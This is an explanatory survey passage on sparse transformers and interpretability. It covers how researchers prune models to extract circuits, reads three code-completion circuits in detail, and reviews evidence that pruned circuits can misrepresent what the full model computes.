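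Circuit size also depends on how well the pruning works. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning and looked for a short rule that predicts where a single weight matters. They found rules that worked reliably on new text for 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled from a model by Gao and colleagues, in which about 99 percent of the weights are zero. Two of Drori's models allow a fairer comparison because they have the same architecture, and the figures were 9.6 percent for the sparse model and 1.5 percent for the dense one. This supports the claim that sparse training makes weights more readable, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models remain unexplained.

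### Sparse weights and sparse activations together

Gao and colleagues also limit activations, though much less strictly. At each node location (the neurons, the attention channels, and the reads and writes of the residual stream), the model keeps the quarter of values with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero.

The residual stream has no such limit, since it is a running sum of everything the layers write, and its entries are rarely exactly zero. The researchers measured its sparsity using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A high value means that most entries lie near zero and a few are large. For example, ten values split evenly between +1 and −1 have a kurtosis of 1, while eight zeros with a 3 and a −3 have a kurtosis of 5. Kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser.

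With L0 and the total number of parameters fixed, limiting activations directly also improved the frontier, but too much activation sparsity made it worse. Weight sparsity allowed more units to be active before features became polysemantic, so the two kinds of sparsity can partly substitute for each other.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested activation sparsity alone. They trained five-layer models on short children's stories. The weights were dense, but each MLP kept only its K largest activations. In the main model, 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP were active on each token. Its neurons averaged 0.87 on the description-based test used for autoencoder latents, compared with 0.67 for a model of the same width without the limit and 0.61 for a narrower dense model with the same loss.

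Activation sparsity was cheap in these models. The validation loss of 35 models roughly followed

loss = 1.70 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the MLP 2.3 times wider brings it back down. At the widest and sparsest setting, however, 23 percent of the neurons were dead, meaning that they almost never activated.

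These results may not conflict with the finding that too much activation sparsity hurts, because the two studies restricted and measured different things. Gao and colleagues restricted attention channels and residual reads as well as neurons, and they counted edges in circuits. Korznikov and colleagues restricted only MLP neurons and scored descriptions of them. Their model's connections are also still dense. Each neuron reads from and writes to all 256 channels of the residual stream, so we can name what a neuron responds to but can't tell from its weights how the response comes about.

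A model with readable neurons can also serve as ground truth for testing the methods of the previous section. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one of its MLP layers and compared the learned directions with the directions the neurons write. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder, so neither recovered the neurons exactly. They also trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. The superposition hypothesis predicts this mixing, which they observed in a small language model rather than a toy model.

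### What the zeros cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of the same capability, both to train and to run.

Most of the difficulty in training sparse models comes from the hardware. A graphics processor does nearly all of its matrix arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. The nonzero weights of a sparse model are scattered, so a tensor core spends almost all its time multiplying by zero. The processor's other units can skip the zeros, but they are far slower. On Nvidia's H100, the tensor cores perform about 989 trillion operations a second and the other units about 60 trillion. Skipping the zeros should in theory be faster once fewer than about 6 percent of the weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1 percent.

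A chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wires that can carry any weight to the right arithmetic unit, so it could never fit in as much arithmetic as a chip for dense blocks. For this reason, Gao and colleagues think it is impossible for sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones.

For each weight matrix, a training step needs three multiplications of about equal size: one for the layer's output, one for the gradient with respect to its input, and one for the gradient with respect to its weights. Sparse weights reduce the compute for the first two in principle. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and top-k needs the full result to select which zeroed weights to restore. Even if the first two took no time, a training step would be at most three times faster. AdamW's running averages are also dense, and keeping only the most important ones made the models noticeably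 worse.

Sparse training doesn't inherently need all of this compute. Gao and colleagues wrote faster sparse code but didn't train with it, because that would have required changes to their software that slowed down experiments. Gradually reducing the number of nonzero weights would take a massive amount of compute at larger scale, but in some of their runs a much faster reduction reached a similar loss.

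Dead neurons waste compute too. The researchers tried to prevent them by not zeroing a weight if that would leave a neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights. Many neurons still died. The rule also raised the loss, had no clear effect on interpretability and may have kept useless neurons alive, and the researchers aren't sure they would use it again. In the children's-story models, giving inactive neurons new random weights every 1,000 steps prevented most neuron death, except at the widest settings. Gao and colleagues list better reinitialization among the improvements they want.

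Gao and colleagues also report that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while preserving interpretability remains a challenge. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists the same limit and the same compute problem. Gao and colleagues aim to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, but they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

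### Attempts at cheaper sparse training

The clearest improvement so far is Drori's new implementation of the method, which ran about three times faster in his tests. That helps, but it is small compared with a factor of 100 or more.

Gao and colleagues suggest spreading the choice of nonzero positions over many steps, as the older method RigL does, to avoid computing the full weight gradient at every step. *DynamicGate MLP Conditional Computation via Learned Structural Dropout and Input Dependent Gating* (2026) describes RigL as training with a fixed pattern of connections for a set number of steps, then removing the connections with the smallest weights and adding the same number where the gradient is largest. RigL needs gradients for the missing connections only when it changes the pattern.

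Other researchers accept a more regular pattern of zeros. Recent Nvidia processors can speed up "2:4" matrices, in which at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero. Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026), in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, combined this pattern with sparse activations in the MLP layers and made pretraining 1.4 to 1.7 times faster with no loss of quality. But the pattern requires only half the weights to be zero, far fewer than 999 in 1,000, and their recipe ends with ordinary dense training, so the finished model needn't be sparse. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that new processor code for irregularly placed zeros speeds up training by up to 24 percent.

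*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) seems to contradict the findings above. It reports that sparse models can match the accuracy of dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations in training. But such counts usually leave out multiplications by zero, which a processor running ordinary matrix code still performs. The study also sets the sparsity level to make the best use of compute, without requiring that people be able to read the circuits.

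Researchers who want to read circuits can use models with fewer zeros. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses the same top-k convention and extracts its main circuits from models in which 75 percent of the weights are zero, as a compromise between readability and size. The share of nonzero weights in these models is 250 times that in OpenAI's sparsest models. Researchers can also make only part of an already trained model sparse, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does with the attention between tokens.

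### Sparsity by experts

Mixture-of-experts models are the one kind of sparse network that companies already train at full scale, because they save compute. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router picks the few sub-networks, or experts, that process each token.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added experts to the toy model of superposition. With 20 features and six dimensions, a dense model represented ten features, any of which could interfere with any other. A model with three two-dimensional experts represented eight, and features in different experts couldn't interfere because only one expert was active at a time. Across larger toy models of equal total size, superposition fell as the number of experts grew. The dense model's reconstruction loss was 0.03 to 0.08 lower, but this gap also shrank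 with more experts.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same trend in 12 real language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of LaTeX, they trained classifiers that could see only one neuron, then two, and so on up to 64. In dense models, a single neuron often did poorly and adding more helped a lot. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly as good as 64. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, did better on this test than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so total size doesn't explain the difference. Sparser routing also helped. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, had neurons that were less clean than those of a Qwen3 model that uses about 6 percent.

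The comparison favors the experts in one respect, because Herbst and colleagues trained and tested each expert's classifier only on the tokens the router sent to that expert, and then took the best expert. The router may already have removed most of the confusing cases, so a neuron that looks monosemantic on its expert's tokens might not look that way on all text. Korznikov and colleagues cite other work for the opposite view, that the units in such models remain polysemantic.

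Herbst and colleagues then treated the whole expert as the unit to explain and had a language model write labels for hundreds of them. They describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. These labels identify an expert's task but don't explain how its dense weights carry it out. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) proposes a layer with wide, sparsely activated experts to make their internal computations easier to interpret, and Gao and colleagues would like to make the experts' weights sparse as well. They reason that if each token uses only some of the parameters, a model could have more nonzero weights before its computations start to overlap.

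## Extracting circuits by pruning, with three read in detail

The sparse models that Gao and colleagues compare have between about 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, far too many to read one by one. To find the weights that matter for a particular behavior, they choose a small task and delete as much of the model as they can while it still does the task, and what remains is the circuit.

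### How the pruning works

The algorithm works on nodes. A node can be a neuron, an attention channel (one entry of a head's query, key or value), or a read or write of one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. In the smallest MLP circuit, one neuron reads from one channel and writes to one channel, which makes 3 nodes and 2 edges.

Every node i has a mask parameter τᵢ between −1 and 1, which determines whether the node is on or off:

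mᵢ = 1 if τᵢ > 0, otherwise 0

activation used = mᵢ xᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) x̄ᵢ

Here xᵢ is the node's normal activation and x̄ᵢ is its average over the pretraining data. A node that is off contributes a constant, so it carries no information about the prompt. The same masks apply to every prompt and token position, so the result is one circuit for the whole task, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt.

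The model's weights stay fixed while the algorithm trains the masks to minimize

objective = task loss + c · (number of nodes that are on)

The researchers started with c = 0.0001. At that value, if switching a node off raises the task loss by 0.00003, the objective falls by 0.00007, so the node should go. If switching it off raises the loss by 0.002, the objective rises by 0.0019, so the node should stay. The on-off step has no usable slope, so training relies on the sigmoid surrogate gradient. Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler method that uses gradients to estimate each node's effect on the loss and keeps the nodes with the largest effects. Learned masks found much smaller circuits than this method did at every level of loss.

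When training ends, the researchers search for the number of nodes at which the task loss is exactly 0.15. They also fit a scale and an offset for the final logits, because pruned models are often badly calibrated. For example, suppose a circuit puts the right answer ahead of the wrong one by 0.5 in logits. The right answer then has a probability of 0.62 and the loss is 0.47, which is above the target. Multiplying the logits by 4 widens the lead to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the same circuit meets the target. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this calibration step is principled in general.

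An alternative to replacing deleted activations with an average is activation patching, which uses the node's value on a paired prompt, such as the same code with a string in place of a set. In early experiments, patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching a node that carries the name changes nothing, and the pruning discards the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token. Averaging over the pretraining data erases the name, so the pruning has to keep those nodes.

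The results also depend heavily on settings such as c and the learning rate. For each combination of model and task, an automated tuner launches 32 rounds of eight pruning runs, or 256 runs in all. Circuits from the early rounds are generally poor, and those from later rounds are much better. A reported circuit is therefore the smallest this search found, and a smaller one may exist.

### Twenty tasks and a 16-fold difference

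Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to predict the next token in a piece of Python code. Each task has two possible answers, as in these examples:

| What the model has to work out | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Which kind of quote closes a string | `")` or `')` |
| Whether a list is flat or nested | `]` or `]]` |
| Whether a variable holds a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
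| Whether a loop is a "for" or a "while" loop | `in` or `:` |
| Whether to read or write a file, given its name | `r` or `w` |
| Whether a loop has one variable or two | `range` or `enumerate` |

A circuit that gave each answer a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, so a circuit with a loss of 0.15 does the task well but not perfectly.

A model's interpretability score is the geometric mean of its 20 circuits' edge counts, so one huge circuit affects it less than it would affect an ordinary average. For three circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 370.

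The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models of equal pretraining loss doesn't depend on the target loss of 0.15. Gao and colleagues pruned both models to a range of target losses and found roughly the same ratio at each. They could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges.

Part of this difference comes from counting edges. If a circuit in a dense model includes 20 channel reads and 20 neurons, all 400 weights between them count as edges, whereas in a sparse model most of those weights are zero. Having fewer edges makes the connections easier to trace, but it doesn't mean the sparse model needs 16 times fewer units. Drori counted nodes instead in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* and still mostly found smaller circuits in sparse models.

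A circuit that reaches the target loss is sufficient for the task. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues froze only the circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task collapsed, and removing larger circuits made it slightly worse. This is good evidence against a complete backup copy of the mechanism elsewhere in the network. But a node could still do different jobs in the full and pruned models, as Drori found in some cases.

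An edge count doesn't show whether a person can follow a circuit either. The average circuits in the comparison of sparse models have hundreds to thousands of edges, so Gao and colleagues picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple and worked each one out by hand.

Each circuit took roughly one researcher-day. Pruning had left in some nodes that had almost no effect on the loss, and the researchers removed these by hand. They also tested their description of each node by changing its activation and checking the effect. The circuit for closing strings comes from one model, and the circuits for nested lists and variable types come from another, which anyone can download as OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

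### Closing a string

After `print("Circuit sparsity`, the model should predict `")`. If the string opened with a single quote, it should predict `')`. The tokenizer treats the opening parenthesis and quote as one token, so the model has to find that token and determine whether it contains a single or double quote.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Six of the edges are in the first MLP layer and three are in one attention head in layer 10. As OpenAI describes it, the circuit starts with one residual channel that encodes single quotes and another that encodes double quotes. Two neurons in the MLP layer then combine these into two new signals:

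- a quote detector, which is positive for either kind of quote
- a quote-type classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one

If we write the presence of each kind of quote as 1 and its absence as 0, the detector acts like the sum of the two original channels and the classifier like their difference. A double quote gives 1 for both the detector and the classifier. A single quote gives 1 for the detector and −1 for the classifier, and any other token gives 0 for both.

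The attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so the score is high at quotes and low elsewhere. Suppose the score is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The quote then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98 percent, of the attention, and the head's output is about 0.98 for a double quote and −0.98 for a single one. The head writes this to one residual channel, which determines the closing quote.

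Gao and colleagues tested whether the query is constant across the whole pretraining distribution. Fixing it at a single value raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The constant therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

On ordinary code, the activation of the channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero outside strings. The researchers chose this channel because it is especially clean, and report that only some of the circuit's nodes have exactly one meaning across the pretraining data.

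### Counting nesting depth

In the list task, the model has to close a flat list such as `[5, 3` with `]` and the inner part of a nested list such as `[[5, 3` with `]]`. The circuit does this in three steps.

The embedding of the token `[` writes to three residual channels, which therefore mark every open bracket. An attention head in layer 2 adds these three channels together in one value channel, which acts as an open-bracket detector.

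Second, the head averages the detector over the context. Its query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so every token gets the same score and therefore the same share of attention. If the detector has the value v at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, the output is

depth signal = v · (number of open brackets) / (number of tokens so far)

Third, a head in layer 4 turns the depth signal into a yes-or-no decision. The model has attention sinks, meaning that each head has an extra learned constant in the denominator of its softmax. The total share of attention that goes to actual tokens is

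Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) / (exp(sink) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

where sⱼ is the score of token j. If the scores are well below the sink, the tokens get almost no attention and the head's output is close to zero. To simplify, treat all the tokens as one token with score s, and set the sink to 10. At s = 7, the token gets 5 percent of the attention, and at s = 13 it gets 95 percent. The head uses the depth signal as its query, so a larger signal means higher scores. Flat lists stay below the sink and nested lists rise above it, and the head then writes a positive value to a channel that favors `]]`.

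The circuit's weak point is that it divides by the number of tokens, so its depth signal shrinks as the list grows. Counting brackets exactly would give the same answer for a list of any length.

In this example with made-up numbers, v is 1 and the threshold is 0.025. The list comes after 40 tokens of other code, `values = [` takes three tokens, and each number in the list takes two, including its comma.

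| Context | Open brackets | Tokens | Depth signal | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 4 numbers | 1 | 51 | 0.020 | `]` (right) |
| Nested list, 4 numbers | 2 | 52 | 0.038 | `]]` (right) |
| Nested list, 30 numbers | 2 | 104 | 0.019 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list, 4 numbers, after a five-token comment containing `[` | 2 | 56 | 0.036 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error in the real model. They put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list, and the model predicted `]]`. They then gave the unpruned model longer and longer nested lists, up to about 70 elements. The activation of the depth channel fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.1, and on the longer lists the model wrongly predicted `]`. They call this context dilution.

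This is better evidence for the mechanism than the ablations are. The researchers used the circuit to predict which inputs would cause errors, and these inputs were unlike those used for pruning. A circuit that only happened to give the right answers on the task would probably not let them predict the full model's errors on other inputs.

Dense models of similar capability also fail on long lists, so the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse training. Dense models may average brackets in the same way, but the shared failure alone doesn't show this, because other mechanisms could also get worse as lists grow.

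The drawing of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand. In the full model, the attention layer after the averaging head does much the same computation and adds its result to the same depth channel. They removed that layer's contribution and scaled up the averaging head's to compensate.

To check that the later layer was redundant, they replaced its contribution with a linear function of the averaging head's contribution. The pretraining loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so the linear replacement reproduces more than 80 percent of the layer's effect. They simplified the last MLP layer in a similar way, and a linear replacement there recovers nearly 80 percent. The researchers warn that careless rescaling of nodes like this can hide superposition. Here the nodes do seem to be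 mostly redundant, but the circuit as drawn is simpler than the actual network.

### Tracking the type of a variable

In the third task, the code sets a variable called `current` to either `set()` or an empty string. Several lines later, `current` appears again, and the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

The token `set()` shows the type but not the name of the variable it belongs to. The later `current` token has the name but not the type. Gao and colleagues believe the model connects them in two copying steps:

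1. An attention head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens. At the token `set()`, it copies in the embedding of `current` from just before, so this position now holds both the type and the name.
2. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the embedding of `current` as both query and key. This gives a high score to the position that now holds the same name, and the head copies the type from there to the final token.

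For example, suppose the code also contains `count = ""`. After the layer 4 head copies the variable names, one position holds "set, current" and another holds "string, count". A search for `current` matches only the position that holds "set", so the model can predict `.add`. Without this first copying step, neither position would hold a name to search for.

Together, the two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels. This account is less complete than the other two. The researchers inferred the algorithm from inspecting the circuit, and describe it as partially interpretable because it doesn't separate neatly into a few activations with one meaning each. OpenAI says such partial explanations can still predict the model's behavior.

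The task is also easier than tracking variables in general because the circuit only has to recognize one name, `current`. A circuit that worked for any name might need many more channels. Another of the 20 tasks varies the name, but Gao and colleagues didn't choose it for a detailed reading.

### Following the edges without a task

The pruning relied on prompts from a chosen task to identify which parts of the model mattered. Gao and colleagues hope that people could eventually read a sparse model without choosing a task first, by labeling each node with the concept it represents and then following its edges to see what the model does with that concept.

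To estimate how hard this would be, the researchers counted all the edges that join each circuit's main components to the rest of the network, including edges the circuit doesn't use.

| Circuit | Components | Edges to the rest of the network | Reading it without task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Probably possible |
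| Counting nesting depth | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from omitted parts | Probably difficult |
| Tracking a variable's type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

The last column gives Gao and colleagues' judgment, which they haven't tested. For the string circuit, someone would have to look at 41 edges and realize that 9 of them form a mechanism for closing strings, which is a manageable amount of work. The other 32 presumably matter for other behaviors or matter little.

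The nesting circuit would take far more. The omitted parts are 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP layer. The researchers could omit them only because they had a task on which to test them. Someone without a task would face all 1,500 edges and wouldn't know which parts were redundant.

The number of paths to follow also multiplies with each step through the network. The string circuit's components have about 10 edges each. If half of them lead forward, following every edge for three steps gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 paths. The nesting circuit's six channels have about 47 edges each, so about 24 would lead forward, giving nearly 14,000 paths. The labels would have to be good enough to rule out most of these paths early.

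Labeling is itself hard. Gao and colleagues say that randomly chosen nodes seem somewhat interpretable, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable rules for only 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of the Gao team's models.

All three circuits also implement very simple behaviors. Replying to Gao and colleagues on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like the goals and principles a model uses in important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviors in more capable models to be extremely large, even under optimistic assumptions, and say people may need automated tools to understand them. They also say capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

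## Whether pruned circuits show what the model computes

Researchers used the nested-list circuit to predict mistakes that the full model then made, so the model very probably does average over brackets. The evidence for most pruned circuits is weaker. It shows only that the circuit can do the task alone and that the model does it badly without the circuit. Drori repeated the work on new models and found circuits that do their task well but don't accurately reflect how the original model does it.

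A pruned circuit's performance may come from the pruning rather than from what the original model computes. In earlier work on image models, researchers took networks with random weights and got good performance just by choosing which parts to switch off. The researchers never trained the weights, so the ability came from the search for the right parts. This result goes further than the better-known lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that random networks contain subnetworks that perform well after training.

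Pruning a language model is also a search through an enormous number of possible circuits. A model with 10,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁷ sets of 30 nodes, and some of them may do a given task by coincidence.

### A replication on simple stories

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on two billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of stories in simple English. One was dense and 128 channels wide. The three sparse ones were 1,024 to 4,096 channels wide, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero. He pruned them on three tasks:

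- **Pronouns.** After "when leo ran to the beach," the model should predict "he".
- **Two names.** After "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", it should predict "her", to match the first name.
- **Question marks.** At the end of a sentence, it should choose between a question mark and a period.

The names came from a list of ten, five male and five female.

The sparse models' advantage in circuit size was weaker on question marks than on the pronoun tasks. The comparison is less clear because the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, from 0.5 to 1.4 million. Drori also kept only the question-mark prompts that the dense model already answered confidently, which may have favored the dense model.

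The circuits looked readable too. In one question-mark circuit, an attention head has a value channel that is positive on words such as "do" and "why" and negative on pronouns, and the head attends more to earlier tokens. If "do" has the value 1, "you" has −1, and the earlier word gets 60 percent of the attention, then "do you" gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while "you do" gives −0.2. The head's output is therefore positive for the word order of a question. However, Drori worked out his circuits from activations in the pruned model, and the same nodes can behave differently in the original.

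### Four mismatches between circuit and model

Drori first pruned a model on a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 95 percent. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but someone who saw only the 30-node circuit couldn't tell from its size that the full model doesn't behave this way.

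Part of that circuit may also be used by the full model. The model has to distinguish male from female names to predict ordinary pronouns, and the circuit had only ten names to sort. Pruning may have kept the model's existing gender detector and linked it to "is" and "when" through connections that normally do something else.

A pruned circuit's attention can also differ from the full model's. One circuit for the pronoun task uses a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so its attention is spread evenly over all the tokens. It still works because the value nodes it kept are strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. If the value is 1 on the name and 0 on the other six tokens, even attention gives 1/7, or about 0.14. With 90 percent of its attention on the name,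 the head would give 0.9, which is larger but has the same sign.

Drori says the full model couldn't use this shortcut, presumably because the head's other value channels would bring in information from the other six tokens. The circuit therefore leaves out the step in which the model finds the name. Gao and colleagues guarded against this kind of error in their string circuit by testing its constant query in the unpruned model.

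Nodes can also change their meaning. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the original model |
|---|---|---|
| A layer 0 node in a two-name circuit | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| An attention output in another two-name circuit | Shows the gender of the first name | Does not depend on the first name at the final token |
| An MLP output in a question-mark circuit | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Does not distinguish questions at the final token |

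The change in the layer 0 node could be fairly harmless. If pruning removed an input that adds 1 for every name, the node's value would go from 1 for male names and 0 for female names to 0 and −1, which differ by the same amount. Such a shift can't explain the other two nodes, because in the original model they carry none of the relevant information at the final token, where the model makes its prediction.

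The fourth test used prompts unlike those in the pruning data. In every two-name prompt Drori used for pruning, the names had opposite genders, so a model could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", both rules give "him". If the second name is "alex" instead, the rule based on the first name still gives "him", but the rule based on the second gives "her".

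Drori pruned the 3,072-channel model 100 times, each time with a different random starting mask and data order. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly follow the first name. Many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they had only the rule based on the second name.

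A circuit like this could still be a real part of the model. If the model combines both rules and gives more weight to the first name, that would explain why it does somewhat worse on same-gender prompts. But anyone who treated the circuit as the whole mechanism would predict the wrong pronoun.

The runs used the same settings, so chance alone determined which circuit Drori got. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as faithful on a task if its accuracy is at most a small amount ε below the full model's, and calls the circuits for that task non-unique if two different ones are faithful. It measures their overlap as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 10 edges that share 2 have an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11. Both pronoun rules can be faithful in this sense on opposite-gender prompts, because faithfulness depends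 only on a circuit's outputs.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) described a related problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. A simplified version of a network can match the original on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. The easiest safeguard is to test the circuit and the full model on prompts where the candidate explanations imply different outputs, as Gao and colleagues did with their misleading comment and long lists.

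### How layer normalization amplifies a small circuit

Layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by its overall size, may help explain how so few nodes can do a task. Suppose the stream has a typical size of 10 just before the final normalization, and 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favors "she". Together they add 5, which becomes 0.5 after the division. If pruning leaves only 5 of those nodes, they add 0.5. But if pruning also reduces the stream's typical size to 1, the result after the division is still 0.5, the same as in the full model.

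Drori confirmed that the stream gets smaller after pruning. To block the effect, he ran the original model on each batch, saved the numbers it divided the stream by, and used them in the pruned model. In the example above, the five nodes would then deliver 0.05 instead of 0.5, so pruning would have to keep far more nodes. The circuits did become much larger at the same loss.

Freezing the normalization didn't consistently make the circuits more faithful. The resulting circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the 3,072-channel model but worse in the 1,024-channel model, which surprised Drori. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so one model may have had luckier settings. He still thinks freezing is right in principle, but it doesn't solve the problem alone.

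### Zero or the average

Drori's circuits also differ from those of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI because he set omitted nodes to zero. Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which preserved any constant contribution that the rest of the network depends on.

Drori set pruned nodes to zero rather than to their average because this gave much smaller circuits at the same loss in nearly all his comparisons. He now thinks the average may have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed about 100 nodes for something as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter on his post generally got smaller circuits with the average, so the effect on size seems to depend on the setup. Zeroing may have helped in Drori's models partly because it shrinks the residual stream, which makes layer normalization amplify it more, but he didn't test this explanation.

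His four mismatches therefore don't show how often OpenAI's own circuits fail in the same ways. But the weakness he describes doesn't depend on the constant. Gao and colleagues considered the objection that averaging puts a network into states it would never normally reach. They answered that such states should hurt performance much more often than they help, so averaging is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. That is reasonable for an ablation picked at random, but pruning compares many ablations and keeps those with the lowest loss, so it can find the rare ones that help.

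The choice of constant also changes the task that the circuit is tested on. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments vary, and one participant in a discussion of the paper says, "The ablation determines the task." If researchers replace a node's value with its average over the task's own prompts, they preserve whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. If they use zero, or an average over general text, the circuit also has to determine that a name comes next.

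*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a third constant, the one that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. This produces smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods. Given Drori's results, this improvement isn't enough to recommend a method, because he adopted zero ablation for the same reason and came to doubt it.

### What the critique leaves open

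Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but says his results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. Some evidence for sparse training doesn't involve pruning, such as the rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found for single weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports a similar search, which found rules for 17 to 35 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and for 5 to 9 percent in two dense ones.

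The claim about circuit size is less secure because it depends on pruning. Drori suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the algorithm to produce circuits that score well on it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

It is hard to measure whether a pruned circuit shows what the model computes. Drori tried ranking nodes by how much the task loss rises when he ablates each one, then counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he tested scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost every input and had no obvious meaning, and he suspects they just keep activations in their usual range. He doesn't trust the measure, because a circuit that leaves out such nodes might still be a good explanation.

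He expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than his circuits because the method for pruning them doesn't directly minimize the loss, but he would like someone to check. The transcoders used to build these graphs can also make them unfaithful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test on a toy network with a known mechanism, in which the transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps. If A causes B and B causes C, such a graph can show A causing C directly and omit B, even though the output is right. The test doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

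### Causal scrubbing

One proposed remedy is to replace activations with ones the model produces on other inputs, rather than with a constant. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which activations can be swapped without changing the network's behavior. The researchers make those swaps and check whether the behavior stays the same. They used this method to refine an account of how a small language model continues repeated patterns, and to study a model that classifies parentheses as balanced or unbalanced.

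Gao and colleagues describe two requirements. If two values of a node supposedly mean the same thing, they must be interchangeable. In the string circuit, for example, the quote-type value from one double-quoted string should work equally well in another. If a node is supposedly irrelevant, its value must be replaceable with any value it takes on the pretraining data.

This requires a description of what each node represents, which pruning doesn't supply. Without those descriptions, researchers can't decide which values are interchangeable. OpenAI's circuits met the requirement about equivalent values on some tasks but not all. In early experiments, the requirement about irrelevant nodes was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, even when the researchers tested it alone. Drori thinks ideas like causal scrubbing are on the right track but may be too strict. Inserting thousands of unrelated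 values at once adds noise that the original network never encounters, so even a correct circuit might fail.

### Removing only some of the omitted nodes

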